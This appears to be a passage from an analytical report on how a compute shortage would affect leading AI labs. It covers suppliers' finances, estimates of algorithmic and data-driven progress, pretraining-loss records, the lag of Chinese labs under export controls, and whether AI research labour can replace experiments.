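OpenAI looks the most exposed of the five to a credit squeeze. One of its suppliers, CoreWeave, is a newer cloud company that borrowed heavily on the expectation that demand would keep soaring. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, described the shares of such companies as collapsing in October while interest rates rose. If lenders refused CoreWeave more credit, it could keep running its existing chips, but OpenAI would lose capacity that CoreWeave had yet to build, so its research would be affected a year or more later. OpenAI's difficulty in raising money this autumn would also make a replacement harder to find.

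Google can protect its own lab from a slowdown in a way that independent labs cannot protect themselves. It owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and planned to use just over half of its capacity in 2026 for its cloud business. It could give those chips to DeepMind as contracts with outside customers expire. Anthropic warns in its listing documents that its suppliers, which also compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs". Google has reasons to hold back, since it would lose rent on the chips and owns a stake in Anthropic.

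Having a rich parent company protects a lab less than it did a few years ago. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. These five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If their shareholders forced them to cut spending, the labs they own and the labs they rent to would have less compute.

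Anthropic is well funded for a company that rents its compute, so its greater risk is that suppliers deliver late. In *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, a Morningstar analyst distinguished capacity under contract from capacity that has power and permits, and said that delays could force Anthropic to limit usage. Anthropic orders from several suppliers, which gives it more room for error than a smaller lab has. It has also begun leasing data centres through its Anthropic Direct programme, with $125.2 billion of rent due over five-year leases. This makes it less dependent on its competitors' clouds, but outside partners still have to find the land and power.

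The spring shortage suggests that finances alone are a poor basis for ranking labs. Anthropic's suppliers were healthy, but it ran short of compute because it had ordered cautiously and then grown faster than it expected.

### What fourfold growth would cost

Once the leading labs use most of the world's compute, they can keep quadrupling theirs only if the world's supply quadruples too. Epoch AI estimates that this would require capital spending on AI to more than double every year, even after allowing for cheaper computing. Large cloud companies' spending has grown about 70% a year.

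Spending would have to grow from $1 trillion in 2027, almost 1% of the world's output today, to more than $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8%. Spending on British railways peaked at 7% of Britain's GDP. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up the whole economy.

If spending stopped rising, labs' computing power would keep growing, but more slowly each year. Suppose the example industry starts with 100 units of chips, buys 150 more in the first year, and then holds its annual spending flat while each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year. Its stock grows 2.5-fold in the first year, 1.8-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third. A lab with a constant share of that stock would grow at the same rate.

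## How much of AI progress comes from compute, and how much from better methods?

The delay calculations so far assume that methods improve threefold a year regardless of compute growth. If chip growth slowed, labs would depend on better methods for most of their progress. Existing estimates of how fast methods improve come from periods when compute was growing quickly. No leading lab has yet had to improve its methods while its research compute stayed flat, so the evidence on that case is indirect.

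### Two ways to separate them

The first way is statistical. Researchers collect models whose training compute, release date and benchmark scores they know or can estimate, and fit a formula such as

capability = a × log₂(training compute) + b × (release date) + constant

Here *a* is the number of points a model gains from a doubling of compute, and *b* is the number it gains from being a year newer with the same compute. Software progress is then a factor of 2^(*b*/*a*) per year, which is how much compute would have to grow to produce the same gain.

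Suppose the best score rises 10 points a year while training compute quadruples, or doubles twice. If each doubling is worth 2.5 points, compute explains 5 points. The other 5 are worth two more doublings, so software progress is equivalent to a fourfold increase in compute. If each doubling is worth 2 points, software progress is eightfold, and if it is worth 3, only about 2.5-fold. A modest error in the value of a doubling therefore changes the answer a great deal. That value is also hard to estimate because newer models usually have both newer methods and more compute, so few models combine new methods with little compute or old methods with a lot.

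Researchers can also do without the formula by picking one level of capability and tracking how the least compute needed to reach it falls over time. This is simpler, but each trend line has only a handful of models, so the results can be absurd. The opinion piece in Epoch AI's newsletter mentions one in which the compute needed falls 30,000-fold a year.

The second way is to run an experiment. Researchers train models with an old recipe and a new one, using several amounts of compute, and work out how much more compute the old recipe needs to match the new one. This removes most of the guesswork, but outsiders can afford to do it only at small scale.

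### From threefold to "dominated"

Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about threefold a year. Their estimate covers only pretraining from 2012 to 2023, so it leaves out later progress and the reinforcement learning behind most recent models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares it with two similar estimates. In 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold from the falling prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

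*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the December 2025 paper behind the ECI, raised the estimate to about sixfold. It combined its capability scale with data on training compute and applied the statistical method above to frontier models.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, gives a higher estimate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023–2025. It tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, and it counts gains from post-training, the stages after pretraining. A commenter on LessWrong objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, account for the result. Their developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with much less. The commenter expected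 an analysis without those two models to agree with earlier work. The lower estimates are more relevant to a shock that hits the leading labs, because a lab at the frontier is not catching up with an inefficient earlier model.

If training compute grows fourfold a year, threefold annual software progress would account for 44% of the growth in effective compute, measured in doublings. Sixfold progress would account for 56%, and tenfold progress, the best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter, would account for 62%.

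These shares are uncertain. The uncertainty ranges that Epoch AI's newsletter collected run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The newsletter's author also concedes a flaw in one of their own papers, which assumed that all labs have equally good software at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high, though it could also make the estimate too low.

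In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He reported that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that outsiders had usually guessed too high. At the rate used in the first section, 100,000 H100s would perform that many operations in about six weeks. Anthropic's whole stock of chips at the end of 2025 could have done it in four days. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the 10^26 limit includes reinforcement learning, though a reply there points out that Kaplan wrote "most", so the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

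Kaplan has access to data that outside researchers lack, and disclosing the figure does not obviously benefit Anthropic. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that doing so hurt the company competitively, and that the lower regulatory threshold it now recommends, 10^25 operations, might affect it more than most other developers (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)).

But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because final runs take only a small part of a lab's research compute. The formula above counts only the compute used to train the model itself, so everything researchers learned from the rest is included in b, as if it came with the passage of time.

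### Research runs on compute too

The estimates describe how fast methods improved while research compute, research staff and spending on data were all growing. This is their main defect for predicting the effects of a shock, which would change at least the growth of research compute.

Economists describe the link with an ideas-production law:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of the software, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. E is research input, which combines researchers' work with the compute for their experiments. The exponent λ sets how much extra input helps. If λ is below 1, doubling the input less than doubles the speed, perhaps because teams duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly good ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, the same effort keeps giving the same percentage gain. If β is positive, each further gain of the same percentage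 takes more effort than the last.

When research input and software efficiency both grow steadily, efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as input. If both have tripled every year, λ/β is 1, but these growth rates alone don't determine the size of either exponent. The table shows software efficiency, as a multiple of its starting value, if research input then stays level.

| Assumption | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
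|---|---|---|---|
| Methods triple every year regardless | 3.0 | 9.0 | 27 |
| λ and β both 0.25 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 11 |
| λ and β both 0.5 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| λ and β both 1 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.3 |

All four rows are consistent with the same history. In the last row, efficiency rises by the same absolute amount each year, so its annual growth falls from threefold to 2.1-fold, then 1.5-fold, then 1.3-fold. Growth slows even though the lab has lost no resources, because sustaining threefold growth would have required three times as much research input by the end of the first year.

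A lab short of compute could still hire researchers, but each extra researcher would add less without more compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, a lab that kept its staff but lost half its research compute would make software progress 27% more slowly. The exponents are a modelling choice, and nobody has measured them well. The labour term also includes AI agents, which need compute themselves, and a later section covers how far they could replace experiments.

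### Methods that pay off only at scale

A freeze would cause a second problem even if research carried on as before, because some methods help large training runs much more than small ones. The benefit of these scale-dependent innovations keeps growing as researchers train bigger models with them, even if no one has another idea.

The best direct evidence comes from Gundlach and colleagues' *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Epoch AI's newsletter examines in detail. In one comparison, they trained two language model designs at many scales of compute: the LSTM, which dominated before 2017, and a modern Transformer, the design behind today's leading models. The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match the Transformer at 10^15 operations, and 26 times as much at 3 × 10^16. Between those two points, each tenfold rise in compute multiplied the Transformer's advantage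 by about 2.6.

Extending the lines to 10^23 operations gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, or 2.23-fold a year. Most of it came from two scale-dependent changes. The first was the move from LSTMs to an early form of the Transformer. The second was Chinchilla rebalancing, which followed the discovery that labs had been building models too large for their amount of training text. The many smaller inventions since then contributed little.

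If this is right, much of the measured software progress comes from compute growth and would stop when compute stopped growing. But the evidence has a serious weakness, because the headline figure extrapolates at least five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiment above 10^18 operations, and none with LSTMs above 10^17. Epoch AI also reported in its newsletter that capabilities had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependence alone cannot explain.

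Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that the effect is real but argues that it is small in the figures AI companies use. He asks whether AI systems could speed up their own development on a fixed stock of chips, which raises the same difficulty as a freeze. The size of the bias depends on how much training compute grew between when a method was discovered and when its benefit was measured.

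In his hypothetical example, a company trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 operations and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 operations, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3-fold. That figure compares the two sets of methods at the larger scale. If the company used the 2026 methods with only 10^25 operations, and the result matched what the 2025 methods achieve with 2.5 × 10^25, the gain at fixed compute would be 2.5-fold.

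In this example, a forecaster who removed the growth in compute but kept the reported software gain would expect 3.3-fold progress in a year with frozen compute. The true figure is 2.5-fold, which is about a quarter less progress when measured in doublings. The gap would be smaller if measurements were taken every few months instead of every year.

Davidson's reasoning is sound, but it depends on a guess about how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question. His argument is also less reassuring about the published estimates than about companies' internal ones. Ho and colleagues' data span more than a decade in which training compute grew by many orders of magnitude, so scale-dependence could have inflated their figure by much more than a quarter.

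### How much is just better data?

If software progress made training ten times more efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient to train than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet the two models' designs are not radically different. Epoch AI suggests in its newsletter that better training data explains much of this discrepancy.

For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took an openly published model recipe and a public body of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained many combinations of the two, with budgets of up to 10^19 operations, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, and adding them explained 88% of the variation in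 scores.

Multiplied together, the gains come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, well below the threefold a year of the older estimates. The experiment covers only public methods and uses about a ten-millionth of the compute that Anthropic gave as the upper limit for most of its recent models, so it would miss most of the benefit of any method that depends on scale.

Patel and Han argue that work on model design mattered mainly because it made large amounts of compute usable. Very large training runs tend to break down as calculations become unstable or memory runs out, and much research went into preventing this. They also expect careful data filtering to help large models less, because a large model can absorb almost all text, while a small one has little capacity to spare for bad text. Running out of good text and repeating it many times also gives worse results.

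A compute freeze would affect these two sources of progress differently. Design work that lets a lab use ten times more chips doesn't help a lab that isn't getting them. Better data helps at any scale, so progress from it should hold up better, at least for a while. But data is limited too, because the internet isn't producing as much new text as it already holds. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data, which models generate to train other models, can fill the gap.

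Even progress from data needs compute. Labs find out which text helps by training models on it, and they generate synthetic data by running models. Distillation, a common technique, trains a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities and needed 3% of its training compute. That thirtyfold reduction doesn't count the compute used to train the original model, which had to be trained first.

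### What the pretraining-loss records add

Pretraining loss measures progress from pretraining alone, whereas benchmark scores reflect every source of progress. To calculate it, researchers show a base model text it has never seen, record the probability it gives to each next token (a word or piece of a word), and average the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

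In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of the models it has trained since GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and GPT-4's was about 0.91, and OpenAI's models have since gone below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%. The model that began to produce OpenAI's major mathematical results had a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of 47%.

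Progress over those years was very uneven. Mowshowitz observes that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in GPT-4.5, a larger model. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 and was then rapid. In METR's analysis of 13 OpenAI models, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the first rate and about one at the second. METR finds the speedup surprising, since standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

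Models still became far more capable during the flat years. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces a comparison from Kaplan's post that puts these OpenAI models on an ECI-style capability scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so readers can compare the slopes of their curves but not the levels.

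In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much models improve beyond what lower pretraining loss explains. He predicted the ECI scores of 19 reasoning models with freely downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from each base model's loss and each model's release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models' scores rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (52%, with a range of 35–75%) did not depend on better pretraining. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading labs' closed models.

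Reinforcement learning, which produced much of the rest of the progress, also takes a great deal of compute, so this evidence doesn't show that half of progress is independent of compute. OpenAI's record also omits each model's training compute, which Raschka would like to see on the horizontal axis. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall in loss came from bigger training runs and how much from better methods.

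### Did OpenAI's methods really speed up?

The break in February 2026 matters for shocks because a real acceleration in methods could make up for a good deal of missing compute. Neither the ECI nor a second capability index, the MCI, shows the break. If METR is right that some models gain less than others from longer outputs, a model could start from a better base and still score no higher than the trend. According to Techkoll, METR calls its claim about longer outputs a hypothesis and reviewed the note containing it less thoroughly than its usual reports.

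The break could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, though Mowshowitz doubts it. The test set consists of OpenAI's own code, and OpenAI admits that the set is small. Newer models train on more code, so their loss on code could fall without a similar improvement elsewhere. Ivanov's results count against that worry, because he got much the same answer whether he measured loss on code, web text or a mixture, though his models were not OpenAI's. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for that.

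gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, makes a more damaging objection. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for those two years. When it solved the problem, it applied the methods it had accumulated and then trained several larger models in quick succession on chips it already had. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have left enough time for this, since outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three to four months. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but calls it the explanation to beat and thinks METR should have included it.

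The record fits gw's account well, since a backlog would produce a long flat stretch followed by a steep fall. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to late 2026, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, almost twice METR's earlier rate but only about a quarter of its later one. But the main evidence is the timing, and a burst of better methods in early 2026 would look the same on the chart. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, expects more to come and thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

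### If compute stopped growing

Each account of software progress gives a different forecast for a lab whose compute stops growing. The table assumes that methods have been improving threefold a year. The second row uses the proportions from Davidson's invented example, and the last two use the ideas-production law with both exponents at 1. The third row uses Greenblatt's weights for labour and compute, with labour still tripling every year while compute stays constant.

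| What drives software progress | Growth in the first year | Growth in the third year |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 3.0-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Time, but some methods need ever larger runs | 2.3-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Labour and compute, and labour keeps growing | 2.5-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Labour and compute, and neither grows | 2.1-fold | 1.3-fold |

Published estimates, including Kaplan's, support the first row only if growth in research compute contributed nothing to the progress they measured. That is very hard to believe, because labs spend most of their research compute on experiments. The third row is probably closer to the truth for the first year or two, and the last row becomes more plausible if AI agents that compete for the same chips do more of the research. Effects that the table lists separately could also combine, so a lab could have both weaker research and methods that no longer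 gain from scale.

The estimates also imply different timing for a slowdown. If most gains come from data, progress could stay close to its old pace until labs used up the obvious improvements. If gw is right, the timing depends heavily on how much unused research a lab has when the shock arrives. OpenAI in 2025 would have had two years of unused research, and its models could have kept improving quickly on a flat supply of chips. By late 2026 it had used much of that research.

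## Do developers with less compute fall behind?

No leading lab has yet worked for a year with a flat supply of chips, but many developers have long had far less compute than the leader. How far behind they are gives some idea of how much compute matters.

Suppose two labs have equally good methods and their compute grows at the same rate, but one has r times as much. The poorer lab reaches each level of effective compute later, by

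lag in months = 12 × log r / log G

where G is the yearly growth in effective compute. At the twelvefold growth used earlier, a lab with half the leader's compute would trail by 3.3 months, and a lab with a seventh of it by 9.4 months. If methods improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, the lags would be 2.3 and 6.3 months.

### Chinese labs under export controls

The United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China, according to Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Chinese factories are unlikely to close the gap soon. In June 2026 testimony, David Feith cited an estimate that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would make 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity that year as the United States. Chinese developers also have less money. Brookings reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years,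 while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

The sevenfold ratio compares countries, and the ratio between individual labs is probably larger. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, while OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud compute, roughly 150 times as much. Z.ai also spends investors' money, so these figures exaggerate the difference, but probably not by enough to bring the ratio down to seven.

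Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips the major constraint on their ambitions. Executives may prefer to blame chips rather than their own company's research, but a company gains little with investors by admitting it is short of chips.

Chinese models have nonetheless stayed fairly close. Epoch AI found that they have trailed American models on the ECI by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The table shows the lag since early 2025. In the ECI rows, the lag is the time since the release of the latest record-holding American model that the Chinese model outscored. The other rows come from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, which matched each Chinese model to the American model closest to it in ability.

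| Chinese model | Release | Months behind | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 | ECI |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 4 | ECI |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 7 | ECI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 | CAISI |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6 | CAISI |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5 | ECI (preliminary) |

The lag has no clear trend, and much of its variation comes from the timing of releases. Alibaba's July model and Moonshot's November model both scored about 145, while the best American score rose from 147 in April to 154 in November. The lag shrinks when a Chinese developer releases a model, then grows until the next release. By November 2026, Wang put the lag at six to nine months, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that it could reach nine months.

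Whether developers with less compute fall behind also depends on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the best American models at front-end coding. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put Kimi K3 only 1.2–1.6 months behind on an Artificial Analysis index that favours everyday coding and agent tasks. But the British and American governments' AI institutes found in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Kimi K3 could not produce the most serious type of software exploit in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest American models did so in 20 on average.

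Developers can also choose tests that make their models look better. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported. CAISI (2026) chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, kept some of them private, and found a gap of eight months.

All of these figures measure how long ago the leaders had the follower's current ability. A forecaster may care more about how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current ability. scaling01 projected that Moonshot would reach the estimated score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview 8.6 months after that model's release, although Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only five months behind by the first measure.

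### What keeps the gap small

If American labs have seven times the compute of Chinese labs, the simple formula gives a lag of 9.4 months, somewhat longer than the lag usually measured. One explanation is that Chinese labs use compute that the national totals leave out. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At an illustrative $30,000 per H100-equivalent, that would buy 100,000 of them, or about 6% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. Alibaba and ByteDance have also trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*.

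Another possible explanation is distillation from American models. In September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts interviewed for *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said this was not the only explanation for their progress. Distillation would fit Kimi K3's uneven results, since it helps most with skills that are easy to observe in a stronger model's responses to customers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason for the model's weak cyber scores.

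Nobody outside the labs knows how much distillation contributes. scaling01 noticed that Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index had risen faster than American ones since about autumn 2025, and listed other possible causes, including that catching up may be easier than leading, that labs may have trained for the index's kind of task, and that the two fastest Chinese labs may have been lucky. Anthropic argues that tighter chip controls and less distillation would preserve a large American lead. It competes with these labs, so it has an interest in both policies.

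American labs also hold back models, so the public gap is smaller than the real one. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview about six weeks before its release, and scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing in the US could add a month to the gap.

According to Wang, Chinese researchers move to American labs for the pay, the colleagues and the much greater compute. Part of the gap that seems to come from talent may therefore come indirectly from compute.

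### Western labs with more and less

American labs can buy the same chips and hire from the same pool of researchers, so comparing them with each other avoids some of these complications. The table combines the compute estimates given earlier with Epoch AI's ECI scores for models from the second half of 2025.

| Lab | Compute at end of 2025, relative to OpenAI | Model and release month | ECI score (range) |
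|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 100% | GPT-5.2, December | 152.0 (148.8–157.2) |
| Google DeepMind | 91% | Gemini 3 Pro, November | 154.0 (151.5–159.4) |
| Anthropic | 68% | Claude Opus 4.5, November | 149.9 (146.7–152.5) |
| xAI | 36% | Grok 4, July | 147.4 (145.1–149.4) |

Labs with more compute have somewhat higher scores here, but the evidence is weak. Most of the ranges overlap, and Grok 4 was five months older than GPT-5.2.

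Anthropic and OpenAI are the most informative pair to compare. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about 70% of OpenAI's, though this was OpenAI's estimate of a rival's capacity. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, so Anthropic's spending may have risen sharply late in 2025. The formula gives a lag of about a month and a half from the power figures and about four months from the bills, but Anthropic's Opus 4.5 came out 11 days after OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and scored within half a point of it.

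Anthropic then pulled ahead. By July 2026, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's ECI scores were rising by 25 points a year and OpenAI's by 14. Without Mythos Preview, whose score is an estimate, Anthropic's rate was 18.

Anthropic's larger research share explains only part of this, because it still spent less than half as much on research compute as OpenAI in 2025. Anthropic probably also benefited from concentrating on coding and business customers, while OpenAI ran a consumer service for hundreds of millions of people and a video model as well. Anthropic's compute was probably growing faster too, so the ratio at the end of 2025 understates its compute relative to OpenAI's in 2026.

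Meta looks like the opposite case. It owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI used, yet it was spending heavily to catch up. By outside estimates, only about half of Meta's compute went to frontier AI in mid-2025, and recommender systems used the rest. Meta made frontier AI a priority late in the year, too late to help most of its 2025 models. Still, its AI lab ended the year with about 84% as much compute as Anthropic by Epoch AI's median estimates, and compute alone cannot explain why it was so much further behind.

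Google owns more AI compute than any other company, so its results are hard to explain if compute decides the ranking. Gemini 3 Pro led the ECI in November 2025, but scaling01 found that by July 2026 Google had fallen behind Chinese developers on the Artificial Analysis index.

The size of the final training run is an even poorer guide. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 operations and that GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month later, used about 6.6 × 10^25. GPT-5 scored 2.6 points higher with less than a seventh of the compute. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking, released the same month as Grok 4, used about a hundredth as much compute and scored only 2.2 points lower. The formula would put it almost two years behind Grok 4, but 2.2 points is about two months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. Epoch AI labels the Grok 4 and GPT-5 figures speculative, and a threefold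 error in each could erase the difference in compute between those two models. But even if Grok 4 used only a third of the estimated compute, it used about 35 times as much as Alibaba's model. These figures also leave out the compute used for experiments and for any stronger models that contributed to each model.

### Why a follower's gap says little about a leader's shortage

A leading developer has to test many methods to find one that works. A follower can skip most of the failures because it knows which abilities are possible and often roughly how the leader achieved them. It can also use a stronger model to write training examples or grade answers.

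The research budgets described earlier fit this account. For each dollar spent on a final training run, OpenAI spent about $9.40 on other research, and the Chinese developer MiniMax about $3.40. If MiniMax had needed proportionally as much exploration as OpenAI, its research compute would have cost 2.4 times as much. MiniMax might also have explored less because it could not afford more, and the comparison covers too few companies to tell.

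The compute needed to match an existing model also falls quickly. By MIRI's contested estimate, it falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year, so a sevenfold drop takes about six to eight months. A lab with a seventh of the leader's compute could trail by that long simply because it has to wait until its compute is enough to match the leader's model. This is close to the measured Chinese lag, but the estimate covers the compute needed to repeat an advance, and a leader that loses compute would still need enough to make the next one.

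A market-wide shortage would therefore slow the followers too, because they would have fewer advances to repeat. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how the gap would change if American labs deliberately slowed down. They separate what Chinese labs achieve with their own compute, talent and data from what they gain through American models, smuggled chips and returning staff. Chinese progress would slow soon after American progress if the American contribution is large, but Chinese labs would catch up if it is small. The current gap in months is consistent with either.

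### From a compute ratio to a lag

If a sevenfold difference in compute caused the whole Chinese lag, and that lag is four to nine months, each halving of a follower's compute adds 1.4 to 3.2 months to its lag. The table applies this rate to other compute ratios.

| Follower's compute, relative to the leader's | Lag from the formula (months) | Lag at the Chinese rate (months) |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 3.3 | 1–3 |
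| One quarter | 6.7 | 3–6 |
| One seventh | 9.4 | 4–9 |

The right-hand column is a rough average for labs that follow someone else. It would be lower if the ratio between individual labs is well above seven, and higher if American labs are keeping much better models to themselves. It predicts little about any one lab, because differences in skill, focus and release dates hide gaps of two or three months. Anthropic caught up with OpenAI using less compute, and Meta trailed Anthropic with nearly as much compute.

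No figure in that column can be defended for a leader that loses compute, because the formula assumes that methods keep improving at the old pace. A follower can come close to that pace by borrowing methods from a leader that still has its chips, but a leader would have to find its own with fewer experiments. The formula gives a delay of 3.3 months for half the compute, as in the first section's example of a lab losing half its chips overnight, and for a leader that is probably closer to the minimum.

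## Could AI researchers make up for missing compute?

A lab that loses chips has to run fewer experiments, but it can choose them better. That takes research labour, which AI agents now supply in large amounts. Agents could make up for some of the missing compute if careful thought can replace experiments and the lab still has enough chips to run the agents.

### Can labour replace experiments?

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution. If compute becomes 1% more expensive relative to researchers' pay, the elasticity is the percentage by which a lab would cut its compute per researcher to produce the same research at the lowest cost. At zero, the lab cannot change the mix, like a taxi firm that needs one driver for every car. At a very high elasticity, either input can replace the other. Economists call the inputs substitutes when the elasticity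 is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

A common formula for the amount of research is

(½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where K is compute, L is labour and σ is the elasticity. The two halves give both inputs equal weight. In the table, a lab with 100 units of each input, and so 100 units of research, loses half its compute.

| Elasticity | Research with the same labour | Research with ten times the labour | Labour needed to get back to 100 |
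|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | No amount is enough |
| 0.5 | 67 | 95 | No amount is quite enough |
| 1 | 71 | 224 | 2 times |
| 2.58 | 73 | 411 | 1.6 times |
| Unlimited | 75 | 525 | 1.5 times |

If labour stays the same, the elasticity makes little difference unless it is close to zero, but it matters a great deal if labour grows tenfold, as AI agents might allow.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the paper measured how much labs raised their compute per employee in response. The estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes.

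They then repeated the estimate with near-frontier experiments in place of raw compute. As models grow, a useful test of a new idea may need a larger training run, so a lab with ten times the chips might run no more useful experiments than before. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra experiments.

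Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every lab. Getting the fraction wrong would do no harm if the true fraction never changed, but a change over time would bias both estimates, especially the second. A fixed ratio means the number of near-frontier experiments never varies, which leaves only headcount to explain once the calculation accounts for training compute. The first estimate uses better data, but adding training compute to the calculation changed the answer, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

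Researchers can save compute by designing experiments carefully and testing ideas at small scale. Sceptics reply that a lab must eventually try an idea on something close to a frontier model. AI could weaken this objection by becoming better than people at predicting large-scale results from small tests. The data end before AI did much research, so they cannot show whether this has happened.

### What METR found at Anthropic

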